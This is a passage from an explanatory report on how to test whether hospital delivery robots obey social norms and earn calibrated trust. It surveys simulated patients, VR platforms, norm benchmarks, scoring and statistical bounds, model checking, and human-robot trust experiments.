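A 41% success rate is better than it sounds, because even the most popular human answer to each scenario would have matched only 49.1% of first choices. Each participant also saw one scenario twice, and 56 of the 99 with usable answers changed their first choice. For norms, the second column of the table is more important, because a robot can do something other than a patient's favourite action without offending them. The model chose something the person had explicitly rejected in about one case in nine.

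Simulated users may also be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language-model users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start, objected less often when something went wrong, and often rated the result more favourably. The users were dealing with a software agent rather than a robot, but a simulated patient who answers in a full sentence and never complains would also spoil a test at Ms Jones's door, much like the visitor who always steps aside.

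Unease seems particularly hard for language models to recognise. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five models the transcripts of 25 older adults' conversations with Furhat, a talking-head robot. The models estimated how each person had felt, from the robot's side of the conversation. Their estimates of enjoyment correlated with the people's own ratings at 0.46 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. For comfort, the correlations ran from −0.44 to −0.67, so the people the models rated most comfortable tended to be those who had found the conversation strangest.

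Lockwood and colleagues think the models mistook engagement for comfort. That's easy to do from a transcript, since a patient can chat politely with a robot while wishing it would leave. The sample was small, the researchers machine-translated the conversations from Swedish, and none of the models was newer than 2025. The models also weren't playing users, but a model that can't recognise discomfort in a real patient's words probably won't portray it convincingly either.

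*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which uses language models in place of the participants in published studies, also reports limited and inconsistent agreement with the human results. The models' answers clustered at two extremes, while people's clustered around one typical answer, and larger models weren't reliably better. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, Gui, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose using models that take images as well as text to simulate pedestrians who encounter a self-driving car. They present the simulations as a quick preview of field studies, which they still call irreplaceable.

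For now, language models seem more useful for finding a robot's faults than for showing that it has none. A robot that offends or confuses a cooperative simulated patient will very likely do the same to real ones, but the tester learns much less from a test that goes smoothly. The tester can also ask the model to play awkward patients, such as one who mistakes the robot for a visitor, and then ask nurses who have met such patients to check a sample of the conversations.

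### Real people in the virtual room

SIGVerse, a platform from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lets a person enter the robot's virtual world. The participant wears a headset, holds a controller in each hand, and moves the head and hands of a virtual figure (Inamura and Mizuchi, *SIGVerse*, 2021). The robot runs on ROS and the scene on Unity, much as on the platforms described earlier. Participant and robot can be in different cities, because the system keeps their copies of the scene synchronised over the Internet.

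The researchers used it for a robot competition in Tokyo in October 2018. In one task, called Human Navigation, the robot has to use speech and pointing to get a person to carry a particular object to a particular place, such as a cup from a table to a kitchen drawer. The person doesn't know in advance what the object is or where it should go. The robot's score depends on how long the person takes, how many questions they ask and how often they get something wrong.

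This makes the task a good model for testing norms. Programmers don't have to predict how someone could misunderstand an instruction, because the participants produce the misunderstandings themselves. The organisers also prepared 28 room layouts so that people couldn't rely on remembering where the kitchen was. In a physical competition, changing the layout would have required moving the furniture.

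The organisers' rules for scoring turned out to be imperfect. Inamura and Mizuchi report that 16 people who hadn't been involved in the competition watched recordings of 196 sessions and rated each from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the rating r from ten measurements x:

r = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₀x₁₀

Each β is how many points the predicted rating changes when that measurement rises by one. An extra 30 seconds on the task lowered the predicted rating by about 0.4 points, and each pointing gesture by the robot raised it by about 0.1. Inamura and Mizuchi highlight how far the participant travelled per second and how often they turned their head, though the statistical evidence for these two measurements was weaker than for time. Nobody had expected them to matter before the competition, and the researchers could measure them only because SIGVerse had recorded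 every movement. The formula's ranking of the teams differed from the rulebook's and was closer to the human raters' ranking.

A hospital that writes its scoring rules in advance could make the same mistake, and would be wise to keep full recordings. It would also need to ask its raters about more than efficiency, which is what the raters in Japan judged. A robot that gave curt, clear orders might have scored very well with them. They also watched the conversation on an ordinary screen and did not take part in it.

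SIGVerse records movements and speech rather than everything the robot's cameras see, which would come to about 500 megabits per second for one of its robots. It can recreate the camera pictures later by replaying the scene. A tester can therefore look at a badly judged approach from the doorway, the bed or the robot's own position. But the replayed participant can't respond to anything new. If the engineers change the robot's greeting, the recorded Ms Jones will still answer the old one, so they'll need another person to test the new one.

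Finding people is easier if they can stay at home. In 2020, during the pandemic, the organisers ran the competition on rented cloud computers, and participants in the Human Navigation task used headsets at home. Their Internet connections varied too much for a fair contest, so the task became an exhibition. The raters needed only an ordinary Windows computer and earned 1,000 yen an hour. Even so, every session takes up a person's time, and people may not act naturally in a headset.

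Researchers could eventually use recordings of real people to build better simulated ones. SIGVerse had no automatic participant in 2021, but Inamura and Mizuchi planned to build one from the recorded sessions. It would at least be based on people who, unlike the pedestrians filmed from above, were dealing with a robot.

### One norm, four kinds of people

The four differ roughly as follows:

| Who plays the people | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | Practical number of trials |
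|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement rules | Paths and distances only | Very low | High | Many thousands |
| Scripts | Only what the writer thought of | Low, after the writing | High | Many thousands |
| Language models | Varied speech, but too agreeable | A small charge per conversation | Moderate, since answers vary | Thousands |
| Real people in VR | Real reactions, if they feel present | High | Low, since people remember | Tens or hundreds |

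Kahn's rule for clinicians is to ask permission to enter and wait for an answer. How much of this a tester can check in a robot depends on the kind of simulated patient. A patient who only follows movement rules can't give permission, so the tester can check whether the robot stops short of the threshold and leaves room for a nurse to come out, but not how it asks to enter. With a scripted patient, the tester can also check whether the robot waits for an answer and stays out after a "no". A language model can generate many less obvious refusals, such as "Give me a minute, love", which a robot might take for a yes. But the hospital can't use it to learn how many real patients would refuse, or how annoyed they would be if the robot came in anyway.

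Only real people can show that the norm itself is wrong. Patients might want the robot to ask to come in on its first visit and enter quietly after that. Real people also do things that nobody would think to script. Gao and Huang mention that young children bullied a robot in a public place by deliberately blocking its way, which led to new research on how robots can recognise and avoid bullies. Invited adults in headsets are less likely to try this, so even a test with real people will miss some of what happens on a ward when grandchildren visit.

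Tests with real people also usually have too few participants to find rare faults. If the robot mistakes a refusal for permission in one delivery out of 100, 20 participants who receive one delivery each have only an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of exposing the fault. A hospital can instead watch how those 20 people refuse and script simulated patients to do the same. If one participant shakes her head without speaking, the tester can give that gesture to a scripted patient and repeat the delivery 10,000 times.

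## What would show that a robot reliably obeys norms?

A robot can make 10,000 simulated deliveries in a virtual ward over a weekend, with every one logged. To decide whether the robot has passed, the hospital also needs to know what counted as a violation, which situations the deliveries covered, and how much a record with no violations proves. Such a record is often weaker evidence than it seems.

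### Asking what the robot should do

The easiest way to test a robot, without having it make any deliveries, is to show a scene to the AI model that will control it and ask what the robot should do. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 such questions about videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint. In one, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, and the model has to pick the best of five actions and the best reason for it. People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%. Without the video, it scored 22.1%, which is worse than always picking the same option. Newer models would probably do better.

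Models do better on written stories. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, neither of them new, correctly answered more than 96% of questions about norms in such stories.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have written similar questions about safety. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an instruction was undesirable, such as one to leave a freshly mopped school corridor without warning signs. With a set of written rules to follow, the best model agreed with people 84.3% of the time. Later that year, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) asked which injury was most likely in a written scene, and three leading models averaged 92.3%. They also showed models pictures and asked them to point to objects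 a robot could handle within given limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms. The answers broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Because the models only had to point to objects, even correct answers would be limited evidence of how a robot would behave when lifting them.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's new model is better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. It can halt a humanoid robot when someone approaches and resume work once the area is clear. Even so, Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare.

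A correct answer about a picture doesn't show that the robot would act on it, partly because the question is a hint. Asking whether a robot may enter a room points to entering as the issue, a hint the robot wouldn't get while fetching a ball. In *NormAct*, Zhao and colleagues found that just naming a broad category of norm, such as traffic rules, raised the models' compliance from 24.7% to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. In tasks that called for washing used dishes, models given no hint reached the goal in 64.7% of runs but followed the norm in none.

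Multiple-choice questions also include the right action among the options, whereas a robot has to come up with it. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models watch a video, propose their own actions, and link each action to visible facts and reasons. The models often proposed plausible actions but had trouble linking them to the right reasons. The researchers also found that people frequently disagreed with the official answers in *EgoNormia*, often because those answers neglected safety or coordination. Some of the model responses marked wrong on *EgoNormia* may therefore have been acceptable.

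Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *EmbodiSafety* that yes-or-no judgements don't adequately test safe decisions, and they include 540 tasks that unfold over time. A quiz is still worth giving first because it takes almost no effort. If a robot's model answers that it's fine to walk in on a sleeping patient, the robot has failed and there is no need to test it in a virtual ward.

### The parts of a behavioural test

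A test of the robot's behavior starts with a list of contexts. Ms Jones's door can be open or shut, she can be awake or asleep, it can be day or night, and she can be alone, with a doctor or with a visitor, which already makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 contexts. To estimate how often the robot would break norms on the ward, the tester should present each context in proportion to how often it occurs there. Giving rare contexts a larger share of the trials is better for finding faults.

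A test has to specify the norms for each context, and each trial has to give the robot a chance to break them, as *NormGym* does. Each trial must also make compliance possible, so Zhao and colleagues verified that every scene in *NormAct* had at least one sequence of actions that reached the goal without violating a norm.

The test should also cover several kinds of norms. In *NormGym*, Li and colleagues used 50 norms in four families: where an agent may go, how or when it may act, how it should behave around others (for example, in a queue), and who gets a shared resource. Claude Opus 5 completed 69.4% of episodes without a violation when the norm was about where to go, but only 30.3% when it was about sharing resources. A hospital that tested only whether its robot stayed out of private rooms could easily overestimate how well the robot would share a lift.

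The next step is to decide whether the robot broke a norm, which a program can do when the norm is precise. For "announce yourself before entering", the rule could be that the robot starts speaking before any part of it crosses the threshold. The program should check the whole visit, not just its end. In *NormAct*, a violation on the way counts even if the robot reaches its goal, and the scorer ignores the model's written reasoning. By the same standard, a robot that enters, backs out and then announces itself has still broken the norm.

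Zhao and colleagues used a language model to score compliance with norms that depend on what the robot says. The scorer agreed with a person on 238 of 240 sampled outputs. One disagreement in 120 is few enough to compare a model that complies a quarter of the time with one that complies two thirds of the time, but too many to evaluate a robot that breaks a norm once in 1,000 visits, because most of the reported violations could be the scorer's mistakes.

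To combine the results, the tester can weight each violation by the norm's deontic force. If norm k has force f_k, applied in n_k trials, and the robot broke it in v_k of them, then

score = 1 − (Σ |f_k| × v_k) / (Σ |f_k| × n_k)

A score of 1 means no violations, and 0 means that the robot broke every norm every time. Here are two robots with invented results, after 100 trials of each norm:

| Norm | Force | Violations by robot A | Violations by robot B |
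|---|---|---|---|
| Announce yourself | 0.8 | 2 | 20 |
| Be quiet | 0.6 | 10 | 1 |
| Be efficient | 0.3 | 30 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both robots have weighted violations of 16.6 out of a possible 170. But robot A is rather slow, while robot B enters one room in five without a word. Most patients would surely prefer robot A. The hospital should therefore look at each norm separately and set a minimum standard for the strong ones, whatever the total score.

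The test should also score the robot using norm forces collected from different people than those who supplied the forces it plans with. Otherwise the test will barely penalise the robot for neglecting a norm whose force is set too low in its own list.

A test of norm compliance also needs to measure whether the robot completes its task, because a robot that does nothing breaks few norms. *NormGym* reports joint success, which requires completing the task without any violations. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the tasks, but its joint success rate was only 55.3%.

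Finally, the tester holds back some contexts from training. Li and colleagues tested each agent both in the layout where it had learned a norm and in a new one. In the new layout, Claude Opus 5's joint success fell only slightly, to 51.3%. A conventional image-based learning program had trained for a million steps on each norm, but its joint success on norms about where to go fell from 44.4% to 8.3%, apparently because it had learned a particular floor plan more than a norm.

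A hospital could hold back a whole ward from training, perhaps one with curtains instead of doors. Changing the wallpaper in a familiar room would be a much weaker test. Once the engineers use a held-back scene to fix a fault, it becomes a training scene, so they need new ones for the next round of testing.

### Measures for a robot on the move

Many of the situations where a delivery robot could break a norm occur in corridors. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) recommends measures that a program can calculate from the paths of the robot and the people around it.

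One of these, called space compliance, is the share of the robot's path that falls within a threshold distance, often half a metre, of a person. Despite the name, a lower figure is better on this definition. If a robot travels 10 metres and is within half a metre of someone for 1 of them, the figure is 10%. A robot handing over a cup has to come that close, so the right threshold depends on the task, and the guidelines recommend that researchers report the one they used. They also recommend reporting the spread of results as well as the average, since a robot can brush against one person in a hundred and still have a high average distance.

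Time to collision is how long it would take the robot to hit someone if both kept moving in a straight line at their present speed. For a head-on meeting,

time to collision = gap between them / speed at which the gap is closing

If a robot and a patient are 3 metres apart and moving towards each other at 0.8 and 0.7 metres per second, their time to collision is 2 seconds, assuming neither changes speed or direction. The tester records the lowest value during the encounter. This detects a robot that charges at people and swerves late, which a measure of distance may miss if the robot swerves widely enough. However, a robot about to turn into a side room gets the same low value as one about to hit the patient.

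Neither measure is much use for a robot that parks in a doorway. Once the people who want to get out have stopped a metre away to wait, nobody is too close and no collision is coming. Francis and colleagues don't list a measure specifically for blocked paths. They do list stalled time, when the robot is barely moving, and failure to progress, when it gets no nearer to its goal for a given period. But a robot waiting politely outside Ms Jones's room is also stalled. Their aggregated time, which is how long a group of cooperating agents takes to reach its goals, comes closer. A tester can run the scene with and without the robot and compare:

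delay caused = people's total time with the robot − their total time without it

If three visitors need 60 seconds in total to leave through an empty doorway and 84 seconds when the robot is there, the robot has added 24 seconds.

A robot gets no credit on any of these measures for saying "excuse me". Francis and colleagues consider this unfair to robots that can talk or signal, because these robots may appear less socially capable than they are. How much each measure should count also depends on the job. For example, politeness should matter less when a robot is rushing an emergency drug to a doctor.

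The guidelines therefore recommend using the calculated measures in simulation to reject bad programs, then asking people to rate the robots that remain. They generally treat people's ratings as the best evidence of whether a robot is sociable, though ratings are expensive and hard to reproduce. A questionnaire should be short, because people answer long ones less reliably. The answer options should fit the questions, so "How safe was the robot's motion?" should offer answers from "unsafe" to "safe", not degrees of agreement. Researchers should also check that people give similar answers when they take the questionnaire again.

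### Who should judge?

A robot's rating depends on the rater's viewpoint. For *Point of View*, researchers at the University of Bonn had 24 people watch a virtual robot pass through a group of pedestrians. Each person saw the scene from overhead, as designers usually do, and through the eyes of two pedestrians, whom the robot passed at distances of 0.95 and 2.53 metres. The robot followed a path from a standard planning program, followed a path from a program that had learned by trial and error, or followed the learned path and nodded its head. Participants rated each of the nine combinations of viewpoint and behaviour on a seven-point scale for sociability (for example, how friendly the robot was) and disturbance (for example, how creepy it was).

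| Viewpoint | Average sociability | Average disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 3.96 | 2.26 |
| Nearer pedestrian | 3.71 | 2.74 |
| Farther pedestrian | 4.22 | 2.23 |

The robot was more disturbing from the nearer pedestrian's viewpoint than from either of the other two. The difference in sociability between the overhead and nearer views could be due to chance. So a designer watching from overhead would have judged the robot's friendliness about right but underestimated how much it disturbed the person beside it. The difference in disturbance was only about half a point, and every average was in the lower half of the scale.

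The nod raised the robot's sociability for the nearer pedestrian from 3.50 to 4.48, but it didn't reduce the disturbance. The robot also slowed to 60% of its normal speed while nodding, so the lower speed may explain part of the improvement.

Ratings also reflect the raters' own attitudes. Participants who were more anxious about interacting with robots found this one less sociable, and their anxiety accounted for 39% of the variation in sociability ratings. That figure is rough because there were only 24 participants, but it suggests that volunteers may rate a robot differently than patients would. The participants were 27 years old on average and had moderate experience with mobile robots, which is probably not true of the patients on most wards.

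The people who build a robot may be the worst judges of whether it obeys norms. Francis and colleagues report in their guidelines that some of them had seen robots collide with visitors after a long run without collisions around the development team. The team had probably learned, without realising it, to keep out of the robot's way.

For the norm of announcing yourself, patients should rate the visit from the virtual bed, and nurses should judge whether the robot followed the ward's procedures. Where they disagree, the hospital shouldn't simply average their answers. In *NoRA*, pairs of trained annotators agreed well on which actions were reasonable in a scene (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on which one to choose (0.61). It seems fairer to pass a robot that takes any action most raters accept than to require the most popular one.

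### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose that the robot makes n deliveries without a violation. If its true violation rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean deliveries, the bound is 1%, so a robot that enters 200 rooms a day could still be breaking the norm twice a day. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, or one violation every 50 days, the hospital needs about 30,000 clean deliveries.

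The bound applies separately to each norm. If only 30 of the 300 deliveries were to sleeping patients, the bound for the norm against waking people is about 10%. A single violation in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If the engineers fix the fault that caused it, they have a different program and need to restart the count from zero.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and trials with the same rater aren't. An easy-going rater may pass everything, so the thirtieth delivery that person approves adds much less information than the first. If each rater judges m trials, and the correlation between one rater's judgements is ρ, then n trials are worth only

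n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 10 raters, 30 trials each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials count as 300 / 3.9, or about 77. The bound is then about 4%, which is eight violations a day. (The correlation has to come from an earlier study, because a perfectly clean record shows no differences between raters.)

Longer sessions can't bring the bound below 3%, because however many deliveries those 10 people judge, their trials carry no more information than 10 / 0.1 = 100 independent ones. If 100 people judge three deliveries each, the same total of 300 trials is equivalent to 250 independent ones, and the bound is 1.2%. A hospital with a limited budget should therefore recruit more people rather than run longer sessions.

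Simulated patients cause the same problem. If the simulator and the robot's program both behave identically every time, replaying one scene 10,000 times counts as one trial. Small variations on a scene help only a little. A robot that passed all 550 scenes in *NormAct* would seem to have a bound of about 0.5%, but Zhao and colleagues made 50 scenes from each of 11 templates by moving objects and people around. If results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the 550 scenes would be equivalent to about 93 independent ones, and the bound would be about 3%. This doesn't undermine the purpose of *NormAct*, which is to compare models that fail most of the time, but a perfect score on such a test is not enough to justify deploying a robot.

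Missed violations weaken the evidence further. If raters notice only 80% of violations, 300 trials without a reported violation are worth 240.

### Searching for hard cases

Random trials are good for estimating a rate but bad for finding rare faults, which often need several unusual conditions at once. Suppose the robot enters without permission only if the curtain is drawn (1 visit in 10), the light is off (1 in 20) and the patient answers with a gesture (1 in 50). If these conditions are independent, they coincide in 1 visit in 10,000. A tester who runs 1,000 random deliveries has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, and running 10,000 raises that chance to only about 63%.

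A program can search for scenes in which the robot breaks a norm. It needs a margin, a number that shows how close the robot came to breaking the norm. For "wait at the threshold until the patient answers", the margin could be the distance between the robot's front edge and the threshold at the moment of the answer. The program runs 100 random scenes and keeps the 10 with the smallest margins. It then changes each of these slightly, with a wetter floor or a slower answer, and runs them again. If the smallest margin goes from 12 centimetres to 5 and then to −3, the program has found a violation, and the engineers have a scene that reproduces it.

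The search works only if near misses can guide it to the fault. Mishearing "no" as "yes" may have no near miss visible on camera. But if the speech recogniser gives a confidence score for each possible answer, the tester can use the wrong answer's score as the margin.

Other faults depend on the meaning of a scene, so testers can't look for them by varying a single setting. Language and image models can generate the scenes instead. Sermanet and colleagues started from ordinary photographs of homes and offices. They used a model to suggest an addition that could lead to trouble, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator to draw it in. The model then wrote several situations and instructions for the new picture. It could also make an existing question harder. One question is whether to mow a steep, slippery slope across or up and down, and the harder version adds that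 the mower has excellent traction and rollover protection.

Jindal and colleagues based their scenes on reports of real injuries from about 100 American hospitals, which reduces the risk of testing only the dangers that a model generates. A hospital could use its file of patients' complaints in the same way. A complaint about a porter who discussed a diagnosis in the lift can become a scene with a robot in the porter's place. Someone who works on the ward should check the scenes, since generated ones may be absurd. Jindal and colleagues had five people answer each question about their written scenes and removed scenes on which the five disagreed too much. For norms, it may be better to keep those scenes and find out why people disagree.

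The share of failures in a search doesn't estimate how often the robot will fail on the ward, because the program selects cases where failure is likely. To estimate that rate, the tester has to weight each case by how common it is. If 1 patient in 50 answers with a headshake and the robot misreads 10% of headshakes, it will break the norm for this reason in about 0.2% of visits. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the robot may be reliable or the search may have missed the cases where it fails.

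### Combining proof, simulation and experiment

For some parts of the robot's program, engineers can check every case. They describe the program's decisions as a set of states, such as "at the door, has asked, no answer yet", with rules for moving from one state to the next. A tool called a model checker then works through every state that the program could reach and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement. For Ms Jones's door, the requirement could be:

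always: if the robot enters, then it has asked and recorded a "yes", or there is an emergency

There are 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 192 combinations of a door that is open or shut, a patient who is awake, asleep or absent, four kinds of company, four possible answers, and whether the robot has asked. A computer can check them all in moments. If it finds no violation, none is possible within that description, even in rare circumstances. If it finds one, it lists the steps that lead to the violation, and the tester can replay them in the simulator.

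The proof covers only what the engineers described. It guarantees that the robot won't enter without recording a "yes", but not that the patient said yes. The engineers still need to measure how often the speech recogniser mistakes a refusal for permission, which they can do without running full deliveries. Suppose that 1 patient in 10 refuses. If the recogniser makes no mistakes on 3,000 recorded refusals, each from a different speaker, the upper bound on its error rate is 1 in 1,000 refusals, or 1 in 10,000 visits. Reaching the same bound by testing complete deliveries at random would have taken 30,000 deliveries. The recordings have to resemble speech on the ward, including weak voices and background noise from televisions.

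A model checker can't work through a large language model in this way, because the model has far too many possible states. Engineers can instead put a small program between the language model and the wheels and prove that program correct. The program blocks the command to enter unless the robot has recorded permission. Google DeepMind uses an AI model for a similar job. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic that includes refusing unsafe commands and asking a person for help when uncertain. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it also covers stopping the robot when hardware fails or someone comes too close. An AI model can judge situations that no programmer listed, but its refusals need statistical testing like the rest of its behaviour. A small fixed program seems better for the few norms that the robot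 must never break, and an AI model for the many that depend on judgement.

Proof, simulation and experiments with people can also correct each other. Suppose the engineers prove that the robot never enters without a "yes", and it passes thousands of simulated deliveries. Then a participant in a headset says "Give me a minute, love", and the robot enters. The proof was valid for the four answers it covered ("yes", "no", silence and something unintelligible), but the speech recogniser had classified this one as "yes". The engineers add "not yet" to the possible answers and run the model checker again. It may now find that a robot told to wait has no rule for when to ask again, so it could stand outside Ms Jones's room indefinitely with her painkillers.

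## What would show that users are right to trust the robot?

Malle and colleagues want the physical robot to be trustworthy to its users, as well as reliable in obeying norms, before it goes to work. People can trust a robot that doesn't deserve it, so a hospital can't check trustworthiness just by asking users whether they trust the robot. A robot deserves trust if it does what people rely on it to do, and their trust is calibrated if it matches how reliably the robot does so. For example, Ms Jones trusts the robot too much if she relaxes around it even though it walks in unannounced on one patient in five, and too little if she calls a nurse whenever it appears even though it is always polite.

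### When does a situation call for trust?

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, define trust as a belief that someone will act in a way that reduces your risk, when you have put something at risk. They add that the possible outcomes must have a particular order of value for the person who trusts:

trust kept > no trust > trust broken

Suppose Ms Jones wants to change her nightgown when a delivery is due. She can rely on the robot to ask before it comes in, or have a nurse watch the door. Relying on the robot is the most convenient option if it asks, but the worst if it doesn't. Having a nurse watch the door is safe but inconvenient. If there were no nurse to call, Ms Jones would have to let the robot come, so a tester couldn't infer from this whether she trusted it.

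The researchers wrote short stories that fitted this pattern and asked people whether the characters' decisions showed trust. In 93% of 640 answers, people agreed with the definition.

### Asking people

People use Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction) to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, "act consistently", "function successfully" or "have errors". These percentages are easier to compare with the robot's record than other kinds of rating are. But "act consistently" covers a lot of behaviour, so a hospital should add a question about the norm itself, such as how often the robot will wait for an answer before entering.

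In Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, people instead rate from 0 to 7 how well words such as "reliable", "competent", "sincere" and "ethical" describe the robot, or answer that a word does not fit. The measure separates trust in the robot's performance from moral trust, which is useful for testing norm compliance. Ms Jones might trust the robot to bring the right tablets but not to keep quiet about them in front of her visitors. However, nobody can say what violation rate would justify a rating of 5 for "ethical".

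People can misunderstand even a simple question about trust. In pilot studies for *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), some participants thought that saying they had not trusted the robot would mean they actively distrusted it. The researchers therefore added a third answer, "Trust was not involved in my decision."

### Watching what people do

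A tester can also record whether people follow the robot's advice, whether they check its work, and how far from it they stand. On the ward, a patient might check the robot's work by reading the label on every packet of tablets. A headset makes some of this easy to measure. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, use one to record the distance people keep from a robot.

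People may use a robot without trusting it. Robinette and colleagues had people navigate a Unity maze on their own computer screens and offered them a simulated robot as a guide. Participants expected a bonus of up to a dollar, which shrank if they took longer than 30 seconds to find the exit. The robot led 60 of them badly, either by a long detour or to a corner with no exit. Of these, 42 chose it again for a second maze. Twenty of those 42 did not say they trusted it, and 12 of the 20 said they were curious.

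When the researchers presented the maze as a building in an emergency and told participants that they would survive only if they got out in time, participants' choices matched their answers more closely. About half of the people whom the robot had led badly refused its help in the second round, compared with one in 30 of those it had led well. Behaviour therefore seems to measure trust better when people risk something they care about by relying on the robot, and a dollar was apparently too little.

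People sometimes do what a robot asks even when they fear the outcome. Wagner and colleagues describe another group's experiment in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 people who thought the robot might be a bomb threat, 13 let it in. The distance people keep from a robot is just as ambiguous a sign of trust, since a patient may step back because she fears the robot or because she is being polite.

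Neither questionnaires nor users' behaviour will reveal mistakes that users don't notice. In the maze pilots, some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. A patient who sleeps through a robot's unannounced visit will trust it as much as before, so the tester has to compare the patient's trust with the full record of what the robot did.

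### Trust can rise without better behaviour

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) describes an experiment in which 319 people followed a simulated robot to a meeting room in an on-screen office. A fire alarm then sounded, and the robot pointed them to an unmarked exit. Among people the robot had led directly to the meeting room, 71% followed its directions, compared with only 24% of those it had taken on a detour through another room.

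After a detour, the robot could persuade people to follow it again with a sentence spoken during the emergency. When it apologised for the detour or promised to be a better guide this time, people followed it about as often as they followed the efficient robot. Telling them that its exit was closer also worked, although the marked exit was about as near. An apology or promise made immediately after the detour had no clear effect.

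None of these messages made the robot a better guide. Similarly, a delivery robot that apologises to Ms Jones for yesterday's intrusion may regain her trust before anyone has fixed the fault.

Users' trust can also depend on their own part in the robot's training. Chi and Malle randomly assigned participants to either teach a virtual robot interactively or supervise it. The robot improved regardless of what its teachers did. Teachers lost less trust than supervisors during the robot's early mistakes, came to trust it more on additional tasks, and took more of the credit for its improvement. These effects appeared even with robots that learned slowly.

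Some of this trust was justified, because the robot did improve. But the difference between teachers and supervisors came only from their roles. A teacher could reasonably guess that a robot that listens to them will manage other tasks too, though that guess was wrong here.

Whether people trust a robot they have taught probably still depends on the robot. In a doctoral thesis on teachable robots, Tarakli (2026) reports that deeper involvement made people more invested, but that favourable views depended strongly on the robot's transparency and behaviour.

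An increase in people's trust in the robot during simulator training is not evidence that it complies with norms. A hospital should keep trust ratings out of the compliance score and collect them from people who didn't teach the robot, because nurses who spent weeks correcting it may be slower than others to notice its remaining mistakes. Overconfidence could also affect the teaching, since Chi and Malle found that people choose their teaching methods partly by how much they trust the robot.

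### Does following norms earn trust?

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *SONAR*, tested this with a physical NAO robot and 25 people at Delft University of Technology. Each person talked with the robot twice, once as a chatbot that only answered and once running SONAR, software that interprets the social situation and applies norms to it. If the SONAR version saw a captain's hat, for example, it saluted, said "Sir" and avoided contractions. Both versions used the same language model.

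People found the norm-aware robot more considerate, more ethical and, especially, more appropriate. They were also more willing to follow its advice. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad write in their abstract that the robot earned more trust, but they report no significant difference in perceived trust in their results. Willingness to follow advice is arguably a form of trust, which would reconcile the two statements. Still, a hospital that asked only about perceived trust could have reached the opposite conclusion from one that asked only about willingness to follow advice.

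The norm-aware robot also started conversations, asked questions and moved more, and several participants described it as livelier. The study can't separate the effect of these habits from the effect of following norms. The researchers compared the two versions on around 60 questions and found a significant difference on 21. They would expect about three by chance, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

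People preferred this robot even though it succeeded in only 77% of its tasks on average. It was supposed to notice which object the person was paying attention to and talk about it, but it managed this in only about half of the sessions. It also brought up objects at the wrong moment 26 times. In another task, it sometimes became deferential too early because it had spotted the captain's hat on the table. The researchers could check whether people who saw more of these errors trusted the robot less, which would be more informative about calibration than the average ratings.

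The robot was also tested in computer simulations of two invented societies, without users. It already knew rules such as "keep your voice low in situations that involve duty", but it had to learn what each society counted as low. It observed 1,000 interactions in each run, and its estimates of the usual distance, volume and amount of movement came close to the true values. The estimates were still fairly accurate when the robot misinterpreted 20% of the situations.

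Collecting more observations of a type of situation before adjusting made the robot less sensitive to outliers but delayed its first adjustment. With 10 observations, it first adjusted after 73 interactions. With 40, it first adjusted after 313, which might take a long time on a quiet ward.

The simulated societies are evidence that the robot can learn local standards from tidy data, since the researchers generated the interactions from the same rules they had given the robot. They provide no evidence about trust, because even if the robot learned exactly how loudly a ward's nurses speak, patients might want it to be quieter than a nurse.

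### Following a faulty robot in an emergency

The on-screen evacuations suggested that people would stop following a robot that had just got lost. But *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, a study by members of the same group, found that people in a physical building still followed one.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants followed a robot during a staged fire emergency, including the half who had seen it perform poorly a few minutes earlier. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or after circling around in a nearby room. While the participant read an article and completed a survey, the researchers filled the hallway with harmless artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarms. The participant came out to find the robot pointing away from the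 way they had come in, contradicting an emergency exit sign.

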